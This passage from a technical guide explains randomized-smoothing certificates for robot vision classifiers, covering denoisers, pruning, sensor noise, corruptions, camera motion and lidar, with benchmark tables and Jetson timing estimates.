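*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) introduced the combination, using denoisers trained for the purpose. The certificate stays sound because the theorem treats the denoiser and the classifier together as one base model. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model instead. Image generators use such models to turn noise into pictures step by step, and training teaches them to estimate the clean image behind many different levels of noise. Each sample takes four steps:

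1. Add Gaussian noise of level σ to the image.
2. Find the diffusion step with the same noise level. At each step, the model expects an image multiplied by √a plus noise with variance 1 − a, where a is a known number that falls from step to step. The right step satisfies σ² = (1 − a)/a.
3. Multiply the noisy image by √a and run the diffusion model once to estimate the clean image.
4. Classify the estimate.

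These diffusion models take pixel values from −1 to 1, which doubles every distance. A noise level of 0.25 becomes 0.5 on that scale, and the designer has to halve the resulting certified radius, or it will be overstated by a factor of two.

The table gives certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 from the comparison by Carlini and colleagues, using the best of three noise levels at each radius. MACER is a training method that directly enlarges a network's certified radius. Fine-tuning means training the classifier briefly on denoised images.

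| Base model | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training (Cohen and colleagues) | 61% | 43% | 32% | 22% |
| Noise training with MACER | 71% | 59% | 46% | 38% |
| Denoiser + Wide-ResNet | 70.6% | 55.7% | 40.0% | 26.1% |
| Denoiser + Wide-ResNet, fine-tuned | 76.7% | 63.8% | 49.5% | 36.4% |
| Denoiser + vision transformer, fine-tuned | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |

At radius 0.25, the best denoised model certifies 18 points more than the original noise-trained network, but MACER gains 10 of those points without adding to the time per sample. At radius 1.0, MACER certifies more than the denoised model. The gain from denoising was larger on ImageNet, where the denoised model certified 71.1% of images at radius 0.5, compared with 57% for the best earlier method. At radius 3, it certified only 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier method. Carlini and colleagues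 suspect that when the noise is very strong, the denoiser adds content that wasn't in the original image and sometimes belongs to another class.

Generating an image takes hundreds of runs of the diffusion model. For smoothing, a single run was more accurate than the usual repeated procedure, which adds fresh noise at every step and so destroys information about the original image. A procedure that used 35 runs without adding noise was more accurate still, raising the Wide-ResNet's accuracy on denoised images at σ = 0.5 from 64% to 73%. However, 35 runs per sample is too much computation for most robots.

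Fine-tuning matters because the denoised images differ from the clean images the classifier learned from. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, derive the difference:

denoised image = clean image + σ × (true noise − estimated noise),

where both noises have a standard deviation of 1. The error therefore tends to grow with σ, which they confirmed on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images. Their remedy is to search, for each training image, for the noise that most misleads the classifier after denoising, and to train the classifier on the result. They report the highest certified accuracies so far on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The extra work is all in training, so the robot's time per sample does not change.

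### What a denoiser adds to each sample

For CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues used a denoiser with 50 million parameters and a vision transformer with 87 million. Together, the two models processed 825 noisy images a second on an A100. Lin and colleagues' ResNet-110 took 9.8 seconds to process 100,000 samples on the same type of card, or about 10,200 a second, so the denoised model takes about 12 times as long per sample. The table is based on the assumption that this ratio also holds on a Jetson Orin Nano.

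| | ResNet-110, noise-trained | Denoiser + vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Time per sample on the Jetson | 0.92 ms | 11.4 ms |
| Samples in 33 ms | 36 | 2 |
| Samples in 1 s | 1,089 | 88 |
| Largest radius in 1 s | 2.49σ | 1.44σ |
| Time for a 100-sample prediction | 0.09 s | 1.1 s |
| Weights in 32-bit numbers | 7 MB | 548 MB |

A robot that can stop for a second could use the denoised model on small images. In that time the model can process 88 samples, enough to certify a radius of 1σ if at most four disagree with the predicted class. A moving robot would not have time within a frame to make a smoothed prediction, even without certifying it. A smaller classifier would shorten the time per sample, but the denoiser would still have to run on every sample.

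The ImageNet version has 857 million parameters, which take up 3.4 gigabytes. Carlini and colleagues report 1.5 seconds per image on an A100 in batches of 32, but they don't make clear whether that time covers one noisy sample or the whole batch. If it covers the batch, each sample takes 47 milliseconds, more than 40 times as long as Cohen and colleagues measured for a ResNet-50. With the same slowdown, the Jetson could process three or four samples a second.

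A denoiser is worth considering when the designer cannot retrain the classifier, for example because another company supplies it. A small denoiser built for the robot should be trained on a range of noise levels. In a test at σ = 0.5, a classifier recognised 60.1% of images cleaned by a denoiser trained only at that level, and 71.6% of images cleaned by one trained on all levels from 0 to 1.

### Removing weights with HYDRA

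Pruning makes a trained network smaller by setting some of its weights to zero. The usual method removes the weights with the smallest absolute values and then fine-tunes the rest. Like an 8-bit version, the pruned network gives different outputs from the original on some noisy copies, so a designer has to certify it again. Kumari and colleagues give the same warning about all methods that speed up smoothing by changing the base model.

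A small weight can still matter for noisy images, so *HYDRA* (Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses the training objective to choose which weights to remove. Each weight gets an adjustable importance score, initially proportional to the weight. The network runs with only the highest-scoring weights, but training on noisy images adjusts all the scores, including those of weights currently left out. After 20 passes through the training images, the method permanently removes the low-scoring weights and fine-tunes the rest.

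The table gives their results for smoothing on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, 10,000 samples and α = 0.001. Certified accuracy is measured at a radius of 0.43. VGG-16 has 15.3 million parameters and Wide-ResNet-28-4 has 6.1 million.

| Weights removed | VGG-16, smallest weights | VGG-16, HYDRA | Wide-ResNet, smallest weights | Wide-ResNet, HYDRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 61.1% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
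| 90% | 59.6% | 60.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| 95% | 56.8% | 59.9% | 59.9% | 62.5% |
| 99% | 44.1% | 54.4% | 49.1% | 56.0% |

Removing 90% of the weights with HYDRA lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Removing 99% lowered it by about seven points, and at that level the choice of which weights to remove made a difference of seven to ten points.

Pruning a large network also worked better than training a sparse one from the start. At 99% sparsity, a VGG-16 trained from scratch classified 24.6% of attacked images correctly, while one pruned with HYDRA classified 41.7% correctly. These figures come from adversarial training and attack tests, so they are only indirect evidence about smoothing.

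In another experiment, Sehwag and colleagues took a VGG-16 trained only on clean images and searched for the half of its weights that worked best under smoothing. The remaining network certified 53.0% of images without fine-tuning. The search used the smoothing objective, so the method still involves training on noise, but the result shows how much the choice of weights alone can achieve.

### Why pruning sometimes raises certified accuracy

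In the HYDRA results, pruning slightly lowered the certified accuracy of smoothed models. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?*, found large increases, but they certified unsmoothed networks with branch and bound, which splits a proof into many cases. Their network had seven layers, the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 2/255, and the verifier had 300 seconds per image. They pruned in up to 16 rounds. After each round, they reset the remaining weights to their initial values and retrained the network.

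| Training on CIFAR-10 | Kept after pruning | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | everything | 82.4% | 1.5% |
| Adversarial | 3% of weights | 62.2% | 23.5% |
| Adversarial | 35% of channels | 56.9% | 26.0% |
| Certified | everything | 54.1% | 43.0% |
| Certified | 13% of weights | 61.0% | 50.1% |
| Certified, with stability penalty | 21% of weights | 62.2% | 51.2% |

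When Li and colleagues kept 3% of the adversarially trained network's weights, its accuracy on attacked images fell from 68.6% to 55.4%, but the verifier could finish a proof in time for a larger share of images.

Pruning makes these proofs easier in two ways. First, it narrows the ranges that interval calculations produce. These calculations add up the sizes of all weights and ignore their signs, so a thousand weights of ±0.01 produce a range ten times as wide as the range of each input, even though their actual effects largely cancel out. Second, pruning reduces the number of unstable neurons, whose range includes both negative and positive values. A ReLU treats the two signs differently, so the verifier has to split each unstable neuron into two cases or use a looser bound. Splitting twenty neurons can produce about a million cases. The stability penalty in the last row of the table discourages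 unstable neurons during training.

Neither effect helps smoothing, because it samples the network's actual predictions. Pruning can enlarge a smoothed model's certified radii only if it makes those predictions more consistent under noise. The HYDRA experiments support this explanation. With certified training based on interval bounds, removing 90% of the weights raised certified accuracy from 45.5% to 47.0%, but the same pruning method slightly lowered certified accuracy with smoothing.

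The gains in the table are probably overstated. Li and colleagues certified every pruned version on the same 200 images and reported the best one, which favours versions that scored well by chance. A score from 200 images can have a standard error of 3.5 points. The jump from 1.5% to over 20% is too large for these effects to explain, but a gain of a few points might not recur on new images.

### Fewer weights and faster inference

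Pruning that leaves zeros scattered through a network mainly saves memory. Ordinary GPU software still multiplies by those zeros, so removing 99% of the weights does not make the network 100 times faster. The Jetson Orin's GPU can skip zeros only in a fixed pattern, two in every group of four weights, which at best halves the time. VGG-16 takes 15.3 megabytes in 8-bit weights. With 1% of the weights left, and two bytes for each one's position, it takes about 0.46 megabytes, which many microcontrollers can store. Sehwag and colleagues found that converting their pruned networks to 8 bits lowered accuracy by less than half a point.

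Removing whole channels makes the layers narrower, so any processor has less to compute. Halving the channels in every layer leaves about a quarter of the multiplications. However, removing channels lowers accuracy more than removing individual weights does. When Sehwag and colleagues removed half the filters from an adversarially trained VGG-16, its accuracy on attacked images fell from about 51% to 38.0%, even with HYDRA. Removing 90% of the individual weights had left it at 49.5%.

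The extra samples can make up for some loss of consistency. Suppose channel pruning halves the time per sample, so that the Jetson draws 72 samples per frame instead of 36. The largest possible radius rises from 0.94σ to 1.33σ. If one of the 36 samples disagreed before pruning, the radius was 0.74σ. After pruning, five of the 72 can disagree and the radius is still 0.80σ, even though the share of agreeing samples has fallen from 97% to 93%. With thousands of samples per image, as in a certificate computed before deployment, the same fall would reduce the radius.

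### Training a small network from a large one

A designer can also start with a small network, the student, and train it to imitate a large one, the teacher. Both receive the same noisy copy of each input, and training adjusts the student until its class probabilities match the teacher's. These probabilities contain more information than a label. For a very noisy picture of a cat, the label is "cat", while the teacher might give 60% to "cat" and 30% to "dog". Kumari and colleagues name one such technique, Certified Robustness Transfer, and caution that these methods often lack a theoretical justification.

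The teacher's certificates do not apply to the student. Suppose the teacher's top-class probability for an image is at least 0.95, and the student gives a different class on at most 8% of noisy copies. The student's probability for that class is then at least 0.87, and the certified radius falls from 1.64σ to 1.13σ. But the designer has to establish the 8% bound by sampling noisy copies of that image, and with those samples could usually certify the student directly.

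The teacher runs only during training, so it can be far too slow for the robot. A denoised model could be the teacher. At 825 images a second on an A100, it could label 100 noisy copies of each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images in 1.7 hours. Carlini and colleagues did not try this, so a designer would have to check whether the student certifies more images than a model trained with ordinary noise training.

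### Reusing the original model's samples

A designer who compares many compressed versions of a network has to certify each one. For ResNet-110 and 500 test images, this takes about 13 hours per version on a Jetson. *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) saves part of this time by measuring how often the changed network disagrees with the original.

Let p be the lower bound on the original's top-class probability for an image, and let ζ be an upper bound on the probability that the two networks give different classes on a noisy copy. If the changed network misses the top class, either the original missed it too or the two disagreed. The changed network's probability is therefore at least p − ζ, and its certified radius is

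R = σ Φ⁻¹(p − ζ), provided that p − ζ is above one half.

The procedure for each test image is as follows.

1. Certify the original network as usual. Store the class, p, the network's answer on every noisy copy, and the seeds that generated the noise.
2. Recreate some of the noisy copies from the seeds and run only the changed network on them.
3. Count the disagreements and compute ζ with the Clopper-Pearson method.
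4. Report the radius from the formula. If p was above about 0.99, certify the changed network in the ordinary way instead, using the same number of new samples.

The failure probabilities of the estimates of p and ζ add up to 0.002 in the experiments. The two estimates can share noise because the proof does not require them to be independent.

The method saves samples because a share close to zero takes fewer samples to estimate precisely than one closer to one half. Suppose p is 0.90 and the networks disagree on 3 of 1,000 copies. Then ζ is 0.013 and the radius is 1.21σ. Certifying the changed network from scratch with 1,000 samples, of which 90% agree, gives only 1.12σ at the same failure probability. Reaching 1.21σ that way would take about 4,900 samples.

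The largest speedup that Ugare and colleagues highlight is 4.1 times, for an 8-bit ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1. Certifying 500 images to the same average radius took 0.71 hours instead of 2.91. The average speedups in their wider tests were smaller.

| Images and network | σ | 8-bit | 5% pruned | 10% pruned | 20% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 0.25 | 1.29× | 1.35× | 1.24× | 1.04× |
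| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 1.0 | 2.6× | 2.7× | 2.25× | 1.63× |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.5 | 1.19× | 1.19× | 1.04× | 0.87× |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1.0 | 1.43× | 1.36× | 1.15× | 0.87× |

The speedup is small at low noise levels, where p is often close to 1 and ordinary certification is already efficient. It also shrinks as pruning removes more weights. On ImageNet, the average ζ was about 0.01 with 5% of the weights removed and 0.07 to 0.09 with 20% removed. Even a ζ of 0.10 reduces a radius of 1.28σ to 0.84σ. HYDRA removes 90% or more of the weights and then fine-tunes, so its networks would probably disagree with the original too often for the method to help.

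The 8-bit results may also be optimistic. Ugare and colleagues used PyTorch's dynamic quantization, which by default leaves convolutions in full precision. If they kept that default, most of each network was unchanged, and a fully 8-bit network could disagree with the original more often.

These savings apply only to a fixed test set. The method needs p and the stored answers for each image it certifies, and a robot has neither for a new frame. The robot would first have to run the original network many times, which takes longer than certifying the small network directly. Even on a test set, if the designer certifies the original on a desktop computer and the compressed version on the robot's board, the seeds must produce identical noise on both machines, but random number generators often differ between processors.

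### Order of work

1. Train a network somewhat larger than the robot can run, on noisy images at the σ the robot will use. A method such as MACER can raise certified accuracy without adding to the time per sample.
2. Compress it. Remove channels if the robot needs more samples per frame, or single weights if memory is the limit. Use noisy images to decide what to remove.
3. Fine-tune the compressed network on fresh noise at the same σ, with 8-bit rounding in the forward pass if the robot will use integers.
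4. Compile the network for the board and time it in batches of the intended size. Compare versions on validation images, with a few thousand samples each or by counting disagreements with a certified original.
5. Choose one version and certify that exact file on the board, using test images that played no part in the choice. Store the file's checksum with σ, the number of samples and α. If anyone later prunes, fine-tunes or recompiles the network, repeat this step.

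## What real sensor noise does to a certificate

Every camera adds noise before the robot adds any for smoothing. A certificate for a recorded image stays true whatever noise the image contains. The certificate often doesn't extend to the image that a noise-free camera would have recorded, though random noise seldom changes the predicted class. Fine grain barely reduces the certified radii, but fog and low contrast can reduce them by more than half.

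The certificate remains valid despite sensor noise because the smoothing theorem applies to whatever numbers reach the model. The full certified radius therefore holds against an attacker who alters the frame after the camera has recorded it. If the attacker alters the scene, the change passes through the camera's processing, which can enlarge it. To certify against changes at the sensor, a designer would have to add the smoothing noise to the raw sensor values and run the camera's processing on every sample.

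### The distance to the noise-free image

Independent noise with standard deviation s on each of d values has an ℓ2 norm of about s√d. One grey level of noise (s = 1/255) gives a norm of √3,072/255 = 0.22 for a 32 × 32 colour image and √150,528/255 = 1.52 for a 224 × 224 one. With so many values, the norm hardly varies from frame to frame.

At σ = 0.25, certifying a radius of 0.22 takes at least 33 unanimous samples. Many small images can be certified at that radius, since Cohen and colleagues certified 61% of CIFAR-10 images at the larger radius of 0.25. For a 224 × 224 image, a certificate at this σ cannot extend far enough to cover the noise-free version, because even 100,000 unanimous samples certify a radius of only 0.95. Covering it at σ = 0.50 would take about 5,900 unanimous samples.

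Two frames of a motionless scene have independent noise, so the distance between them is √2 times the size of the noise in one frame, or 0.31 for the small image and 2.15 for the large one. A certificate for one frame may therefore not cover the next.

### Why random noise seldom changes the class

A certificate covers changes to the image in every direction, including the worst one, but random noise almost never points in the worst direction. Noise of one grey level moves the image by only about 0.004 along any one direction chosen beforehand, whatever the image size.

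The effect on the smoothed model has a simple formula. The camera adds Gaussian noise of deviation s, and the smoothing procedure adds more of deviation σ. The sum of two independent Gaussians is a Gaussian whose variance is the sum of theirs. Averaged over the camera's noise, the base model therefore votes exactly as it would on the noise-free image at a noise level of

√(σ² + s²).

For σ = 0.25 and s = 1/255, this is 0.25003. Ten grey levels of camera noise raise it only to 0.253.

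Even such a small increase in noise could make a base model perform worse, because the typical norm of the noise rises with its level and a network could in principle detect the difference. Under a normal approximation, the radius that corresponds to the average vote falls by about √(d/2) s²/σ in the worst case over all base models. The table applies this bound to σ = 0.25.

| Camera noise | Norm, 32 × 32 | Largest loss of radius | Norm, 224 × 224 | Largest loss of radius |
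|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grey level | 0.22 | 0.002 | 1.52 | 0.02 |
| 2 grey levels | 0.43 | 0.01 | 3.04 | 0.07 |
| 5 grey levels | 1.09 | 0.06 | 7.61 | 0.42 |
| 10 grey levels | 2.17 | 0.24 | 15.2 | 1.7 |

With noise of one grey level, the loss is about 1/90 of the norm. With ten grey levels on a large image, the worst-case loss exceeds any radius available at this σ, so the certificate no longer guarantees the robot's safety against that noise. A network trained on noise has no obvious reason to reach this worst case, but a designer who expects this much noise should test whether it does.

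The radius for an individual frame can also fall below the average. The radius can't change by more than the image does, so Gaussian concentration, a standard result about such functions, limits how far it can be from its average. In all but one frame in a thousand, it is at most 3.7s below its average, or 0.015 for noise of one grey level. Adding the loss in the table gives a total drop of at most about 0.02 for the small image and 0.03 for the large one. The same limit applies above the average, so for a given scene, camera noise of one grey level has at most about a 0.001 chance of giving a particular wrong class a radius above 0.03.

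Good performance under random noise, however, does not imply safety from attack, as the iCub experiments showed. Suppose noise with a standard deviation of ten grey levels makes a network misclassify 1% of the copies of a 224 × 224 image. If the boundary between the classes is flat, it is 2.33 standard deviations of the noise away. An attacker then needs a change with a norm of only 0.09, even though the network handles nearly all random changes with a norm of 15. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) present theoretical and experimental evidence that errors under noise and errors under attack have the same cause. They recommend that anyone proposing a defence also test it on realistic image corruptions.

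### Noise from a real camera

Real camera noise varies in strength from pixel to pixel and is correlated between pixels. Shot noise occurs because light arrives as separate photons. A pixel that collects N electrons on average has a random error of about √N, so bright pixels have more noise in absolute terms and dark ones have more relative to their signal. The electronics add read noise, which doesn't depend on brightness.

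The table shows the result for an assumed sensor whose pixels hold up to 10,000 electrons, with a read noise of 3 electrons. In dim light, the camera amplifies both the signal and the noise. The values are in grey levels, before the camera brightens dark tones for display.

| Pixel brightness | Normal gain | 16 times the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.6 | 10.3 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 3.5 |
| 1% | 0.3 | 1.6 |

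Processing then spreads the errors to neighbouring pixels. Most colour cameras measure only one colour at each pixel and fill in the other two from its neighbours. Averaging four neighbours halves the noise in the filled-in value but also makes nearby errors similar. Denoising software removes fine grain and often leaves soft blotches. JPEG compression rounds the strength of patterns within blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, so its errors depend on the image and extend across each block.

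Correlated noise is more dangerous than independent noise of the same size. If all 48 values in a 4 × 4 block of colour pixels rise and fall together, the noise along that pattern has a standard deviation of √48 × s, about seven times s. In the extreme case, every value in the image changes together, so the noise is a change in brightness and lies entirely along one direction.

The reliable test is to record a few hundred frames of a motionless scene with fixed exposure, run the smoothed model on each, and see how much the predicted class and certified radius vary. The recorded frames include every correlation in the camera's noise. The test should be repeated in the dimmest light the robot will work in.

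Camera noise cannot replace the Gaussian noise that smoothing adds, for several reasons:

- **It is too weak.** Three grey levels correspond to σ = 0.012. Even 100,000 unanimous samples would certify a radius of only 0.045.
- **It depends on the image.** The proof compares two noise clouds of identical shape. An attacker who brightens a pixel also changes the shape of its shot noise, and two very dark pixels may have so little noise that their clouds hardly overlap.
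- **Each frame contains only one draw.** A hundred draws take 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second, and both the scene and the robot would have to stay still. Some sensor errors also repeat in every frame.
- **An attacker may act after the camera.** The noise in the recorded image is then fixed, and the attacker can see it.

Counting the camera's noise towards σ would barely reduce the noise the robot has to add. With camera noise of three grey levels, the robot would add noise at a level of 0.2497 instead of 0.25.

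### Certified radii in fog, blur and low contrast

A robot may certify far fewer images outdoors than its designer did in the laboratory, even if each certificate is true. Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, measured this with CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths to the CIFAR-10 test images. They certified a ResNet-110 at σ = 0.25 with 100,000 samples per image.

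They report the average certified radius, which counts a misclassified image as having radius zero. It equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, so it summarises accuracy at all radii in one number. The table compares ordinary noise training with two remedies. Consistency training trains the network to give similar answers on different noisy copies of an image. FourierMix, the method Sun and colleagues propose, adds altered training images and applies the consistency requirement to them too.

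| Test images | Noise training | With consistency training | With FourierMix and consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.461 | 0.535 | 0.535 |
| Shot noise | 0.448 | 0.514 | 0.530 |
| JPEG compression | 0.440 | 0.521 | 0.524 |
| Defocus blur | 0.380 | 0.471 | 0.492 |
| Motion blur | 0.338 | 0.443 | 0.464 |
| Frost | 0.347 | 0.378 | 0.432 |
| Fog | 0.187 | 0.235 | 0.275 |
| Low contrast | 0.137 | 0.185 | 0.220 |
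| Average of all 15 corruptions | 0.363 | 0.439 | 0.460 |

Shot noise reduced the noise-trained model's average radius by only 3%, and JPEG compression by 5%. Motion blur reduced it by 27%, fog by 59% and low contrast by 70%. The loss was larger on ImageNet, where the average radius of a ResNet-50 at σ = 0.5 fell from 0.600 to 0.256, averaged over the corruptions.

Sun and colleagues attribute this to spatial frequency, how quickly brightness varies across an image. Natural images contain mostly slow variation, while independent Gaussian noise contains all frequencies equally, so relative to the image it disturbs fine detail most. Training on this noise teaches the network to ignore fine detail and depend on slow variation, which is what fog and low contrast change. To check this, they added patterns of a single frequency, each with an ℓ2 norm of 4, to the test images. The average radius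 was below 0.3 for slowly and moderately varying patterns with all three training methods, but stayed high for fine patterns.

They argue that the foggy and low-contrast images are not simply too difficult, because other networks classify them well. However, those networks classify them without added noise. Cutting contrast to a quarter shrinks all differences between images to a quarter, so noise at σ = 0.25 hides as much as noise at σ = 1.00 would on a normal image, and a radius of 0.25 becomes as demanding as a radius of 1.00. In Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, raising both from 0.25 to 1.00 lowers plain accuracy from 77% to 47% and certified accuracy from 61% to 22%. Better training can recover only part of this loss.

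The same calculation applies to underexposed images, which the collection does not include. A lamp or a longer exposure helps because it increases the real signal, though a longer exposure can blur images from a moving robot. Brightening the images in software does not help, because it enlarges an attacker's changes by the same factor as the signal.

FourierMix randomly alters the strength and position of the wave patterns that make up a training image, by similar proportions at every frequency. It then mixes three such versions with shifted or rotated copies and the original. Compared with ordinary noise training, the full method raised the average over the corruptions by 27%, to 0.460. Most of that gain came from consistency training, which reached 0.439 without any of the new images. On ImageNet, the new images raised the average only from 0.395 to 0.399. They helped more with fog, frost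 and low contrast on CIFAR-10. Neither remedy adds to the time per sample on the robot.

Another measure, which takes almost no work, is to remove the layer that rescales the input to a standard range. Sun and colleagues did this because they found that the layer worsened certification on corrupted images. They also suggest adapting the network to its surroundings while it runs. A certificate applies to one fixed base model, so the robot would have to finish adapting the network before drawing the samples for a certificate.

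### Certifying the corruption itself

If a few numbers can describe a corruption, smoothing can add noise to those numbers instead of to pixel values. *TSS* (2020), short for transformation-specific smoothing, develops this idea. To certify against horizontal shifts, for example, TSS shifts the image by random amounts and counts the base model's votes. If the shifts have a standard deviation of 5 pixels and the top-class probability is 0.95, the usual formula gives a radius of 1.645 × 5, or about 8 pixels. The formula still holds because two shifts in a row are equivalent to one shift by their sum.

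*TSS* reports the first useful certificates against changes of this kind on ImageNet. *GSmooth* (2022) extends the approach to more complicated changes, including pixelation, and reports similar performance to *TSS* on simple ones such as Gaussian blur and shifts.

A blur certificate for a sharp image guarantees that blurring the image by up to a given amount will not change the predicted class. Certified accuracy on sharp test images is therefore useful before deployment. But a moving robot has only the blurred image and cannot restore the information that blur removed, so a certificate computed for that image covers only further blurring.

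### Camera movement

A small change in a camera's position can alter thousands of pixels, so a pixel certificate rarely covers it. *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2022; not the LipNeXt group) applies smoothing to the camera's position and angle instead.

1. Build a dense cloud of coloured 3D points covering the whole scene.
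2. Draw a random camera movement from a Gaussian distribution, and render the view from the new position.
3. Run the base model on that view.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times, and compute a lower bound p on the top-class probability.

For a movement along or around one axis, the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), with σ in centimetres or degrees. For combined movements, the procedure divides each part by its own σ, squares the results and adds them up. The class stays the same as long as the square root of this sum is below Φ⁻¹(p). All rotation must be around one fixed axis.

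The tests used MetaRoom, a simulated room with one of 20 objects on a table. The results table is for a ResNet-50 trained on images from randomly moved cameras, with σ equal to the certified range and 99% confidence.

| Movement | Certified range | Accuracy without movement | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards or backwards | 10 cm | 86.7% | 81.7% |
| Sideways | 5 cm | 86.7% | 70.8% |
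| Up or down | 5 cm | 94.2% | 89.2% |
| Rolling | 7° | 95.0% | 88.3% |
| Pitching | 2.5° | 94.2% | 86.7% |
| Turning left or right | 2.5° | 99.2% | 96.7% |

These figures are high, but they come from 120 test images, so a result near 80% has a standard error of almost four percentage points. Certifying a range equal to σ at 99% confidence takes only 27 samples if they all get the same label. Rendering the samples is a greater obstacle than their number, because each one requires a new view of the scene and a robot in an unfamiliar room has no complete point cloud to render it from.

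Hu and colleagues also tested a real robot arm with a camera on its hand. They trained a classifier on six objects and tested it on 114 images, moving the camera by up to 1.25 cm or 2.5° on each axis. An image counted as correct only if the model classified it correctly at all ten positions. Smoothing with ten samples raised this accuracy from 74.6% to 75.4% for turning and from 78.1% to 81.6% for vertical movement. Across the six axes, smoothing gained between zero and four images out of 114.

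The team computed no certificates on the arm. With ten unanimous samples, σ = 0.625 cm and 99% confidence, they could have certified robustness to a movement of only 2 mm. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that smoothing helps a real robot, but none that certification works on one.

### Certifying camera movement with pixel noise

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations*, return to ordinary pixel noise. They choose thousands of camera positions across the range of movement, then render and certify the view from each one. The positions are so close together that, in any view between two neighbours, each pixel has the same value as in one of the two neighbouring views. If the certificates are large enough to cover the gaps between positions, they cover the whole range.

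This method suits a robot better in one respect, because it needs renderings only to certify test scenes beforehand. In operation, the robot adds noise to its own frame and makes an ordinary smoothed prediction. One version needs only the points visible in a single frame, which a depth camera can supply, and an assumption about the shape of the hidden parts of the scene.

The certified accuracies are much lower. The "approximately 80% certified accuracy" reported in the abstract, with 30% of the rendered images, is relative to the earlier method. The table gives the actual figures for forward and backward movement. The pixel-noise models include a diffusion denoiser.

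| Range | Smoothing over camera movement | Smoothing over pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 49.1% | 39.2% |
| 20 mm | 47.5% | 30.0% |

Without the denoiser, pixel smoothing certified only 22.3% at 10 mm. The comparison also understates the earlier method, because both methods used networks trained for pixel noise. With a network trained on images from moved cameras, the earlier method certified 81.7% at ten times the range.

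The pixel method used about 3,500 views for a range of 10 mm, compared with 10,000 for the earlier method, but this does not mean less computation overall, because its theorem requires a probability estimate for every view. At 10,000 noisy copies per view, one test image takes 35 million runs of the network. Even at the speed of ResNet-110 on small images, a Jetson Orin Nano would need about nine hours. The designer must also divide α among the views, which lowers the largest radius that 10,000 samples can certify from 3.20σ to 2.97σ. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not validate the method in the real world.

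### Proofs without sampling for camera movement

*Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations*, a 2023 workshop paper, argues that a sampled certificate may be false and proposes a deterministic proof instead. Such proofs still cover only very small movements. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* included a test based on MetaRoom, with networks of four and six convolutional layers and images of 32 × 56 pixels. Its example ranges are 0.01 millimetres and 0.00025 degrees, while the smoothing results above cover ranges ten thousand times as large.

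*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the problem by restricting it to flat surfaces such as traffic signs, road markings and work tables. For a flat surface, a formula gives the new position of every point from the camera's movement, so the method needs neither a point cloud nor a renderer. It calculates how each pixel's value changes with the movement and encloses the resulting curve between straight-line bounds. A limit on the curve's steepness guarantees that the bounds also hold between the sampled positions. An ordinary network verifier then checks whether any image within the bounds could change the class.

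Durand and colleagues report that their bounds are up to 7% tighter than those of an earlier method and take up to 89% less time. They applied the method to a network that recognises runways and found it vulnerable to camera movement. The method assumes that the lens distortion is known and that nothing blocks the surface as the view changes. If the camera only rotates about its centre, the formula also holds for scenes that are not flat, which could suit a robot with a turning head. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) extends this kind of verification from image classes to the movements a robot chooses.

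### Certificates for lidar

A lidar measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of 3D points. Independent range errors add up across points as they do across pixels. An error of 2 cm on each of 1,000 points has an ℓ2 norm of 63 cm, although each point has hardly moved. A certificate that limits the ℓ2 norm over all points is therefore as hard to interpret as one for pixels.

*COMMIT* (2024) certifies systems that combine a camera and a lidar to find the vehicle ahead. It uses smoothing designed for both sensors and covers rotations and shifts within a stated range. Within that range, it guarantees that the system reports a box for the vehicle with at least a set confidence. It also guarantees that the box overlaps the true one by at least a set amount, measured as the volume the two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover.

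A typical guarantee might be that for any rotation of up to 10°, the system finds the car with an overlap above 0.5. This still allows a box of the right size to be displaced lengthwise by just under a third of the car's length, or about 1.5 metres for a car 4.5 metres long. A robot that must stop close to an obstacle needs a stricter limit. A guarantee against rotations and shifts also doesn't cover false points that an attacker creates by shining a laser at the sensor.

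Detection errors also affect the software that uses the detections. *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2024) applies smoothing to a model that predicts people's paths from their recent positions. In an example from one real driving scene, an attack moved the ordinary model's prediction by more than 2 metres, while the smoothed model's predictions stayed within the certified bound. Even without an attacker, the ordinary model made a large error when it was given positions from an automatic detector and tracker instead of the true ones. A designer would need results from many scenes to judge how often the bound is small enough to be useful.

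### Patches, projected light and other large changes

The patch in the first section had an ℓ2 norm far larger than an ordinary certified radius, and smaller or fainter physical changes can also exceed that radius. The table gives calculated examples for a 224 × 224 colour image. For comparison, if all 100,000 samples receive the same label, the certified radius is 0.95 at σ = 0.25 and 3.81 at σ = 1.00.

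| Change | ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|
| Whole image brighter by 1 grey level | 1.5 |
| Sticker of 5 × 5 pixels, each value changed by half its range | 4.3 |
| Whole image brighter by 5 grey levels | 7.6 |
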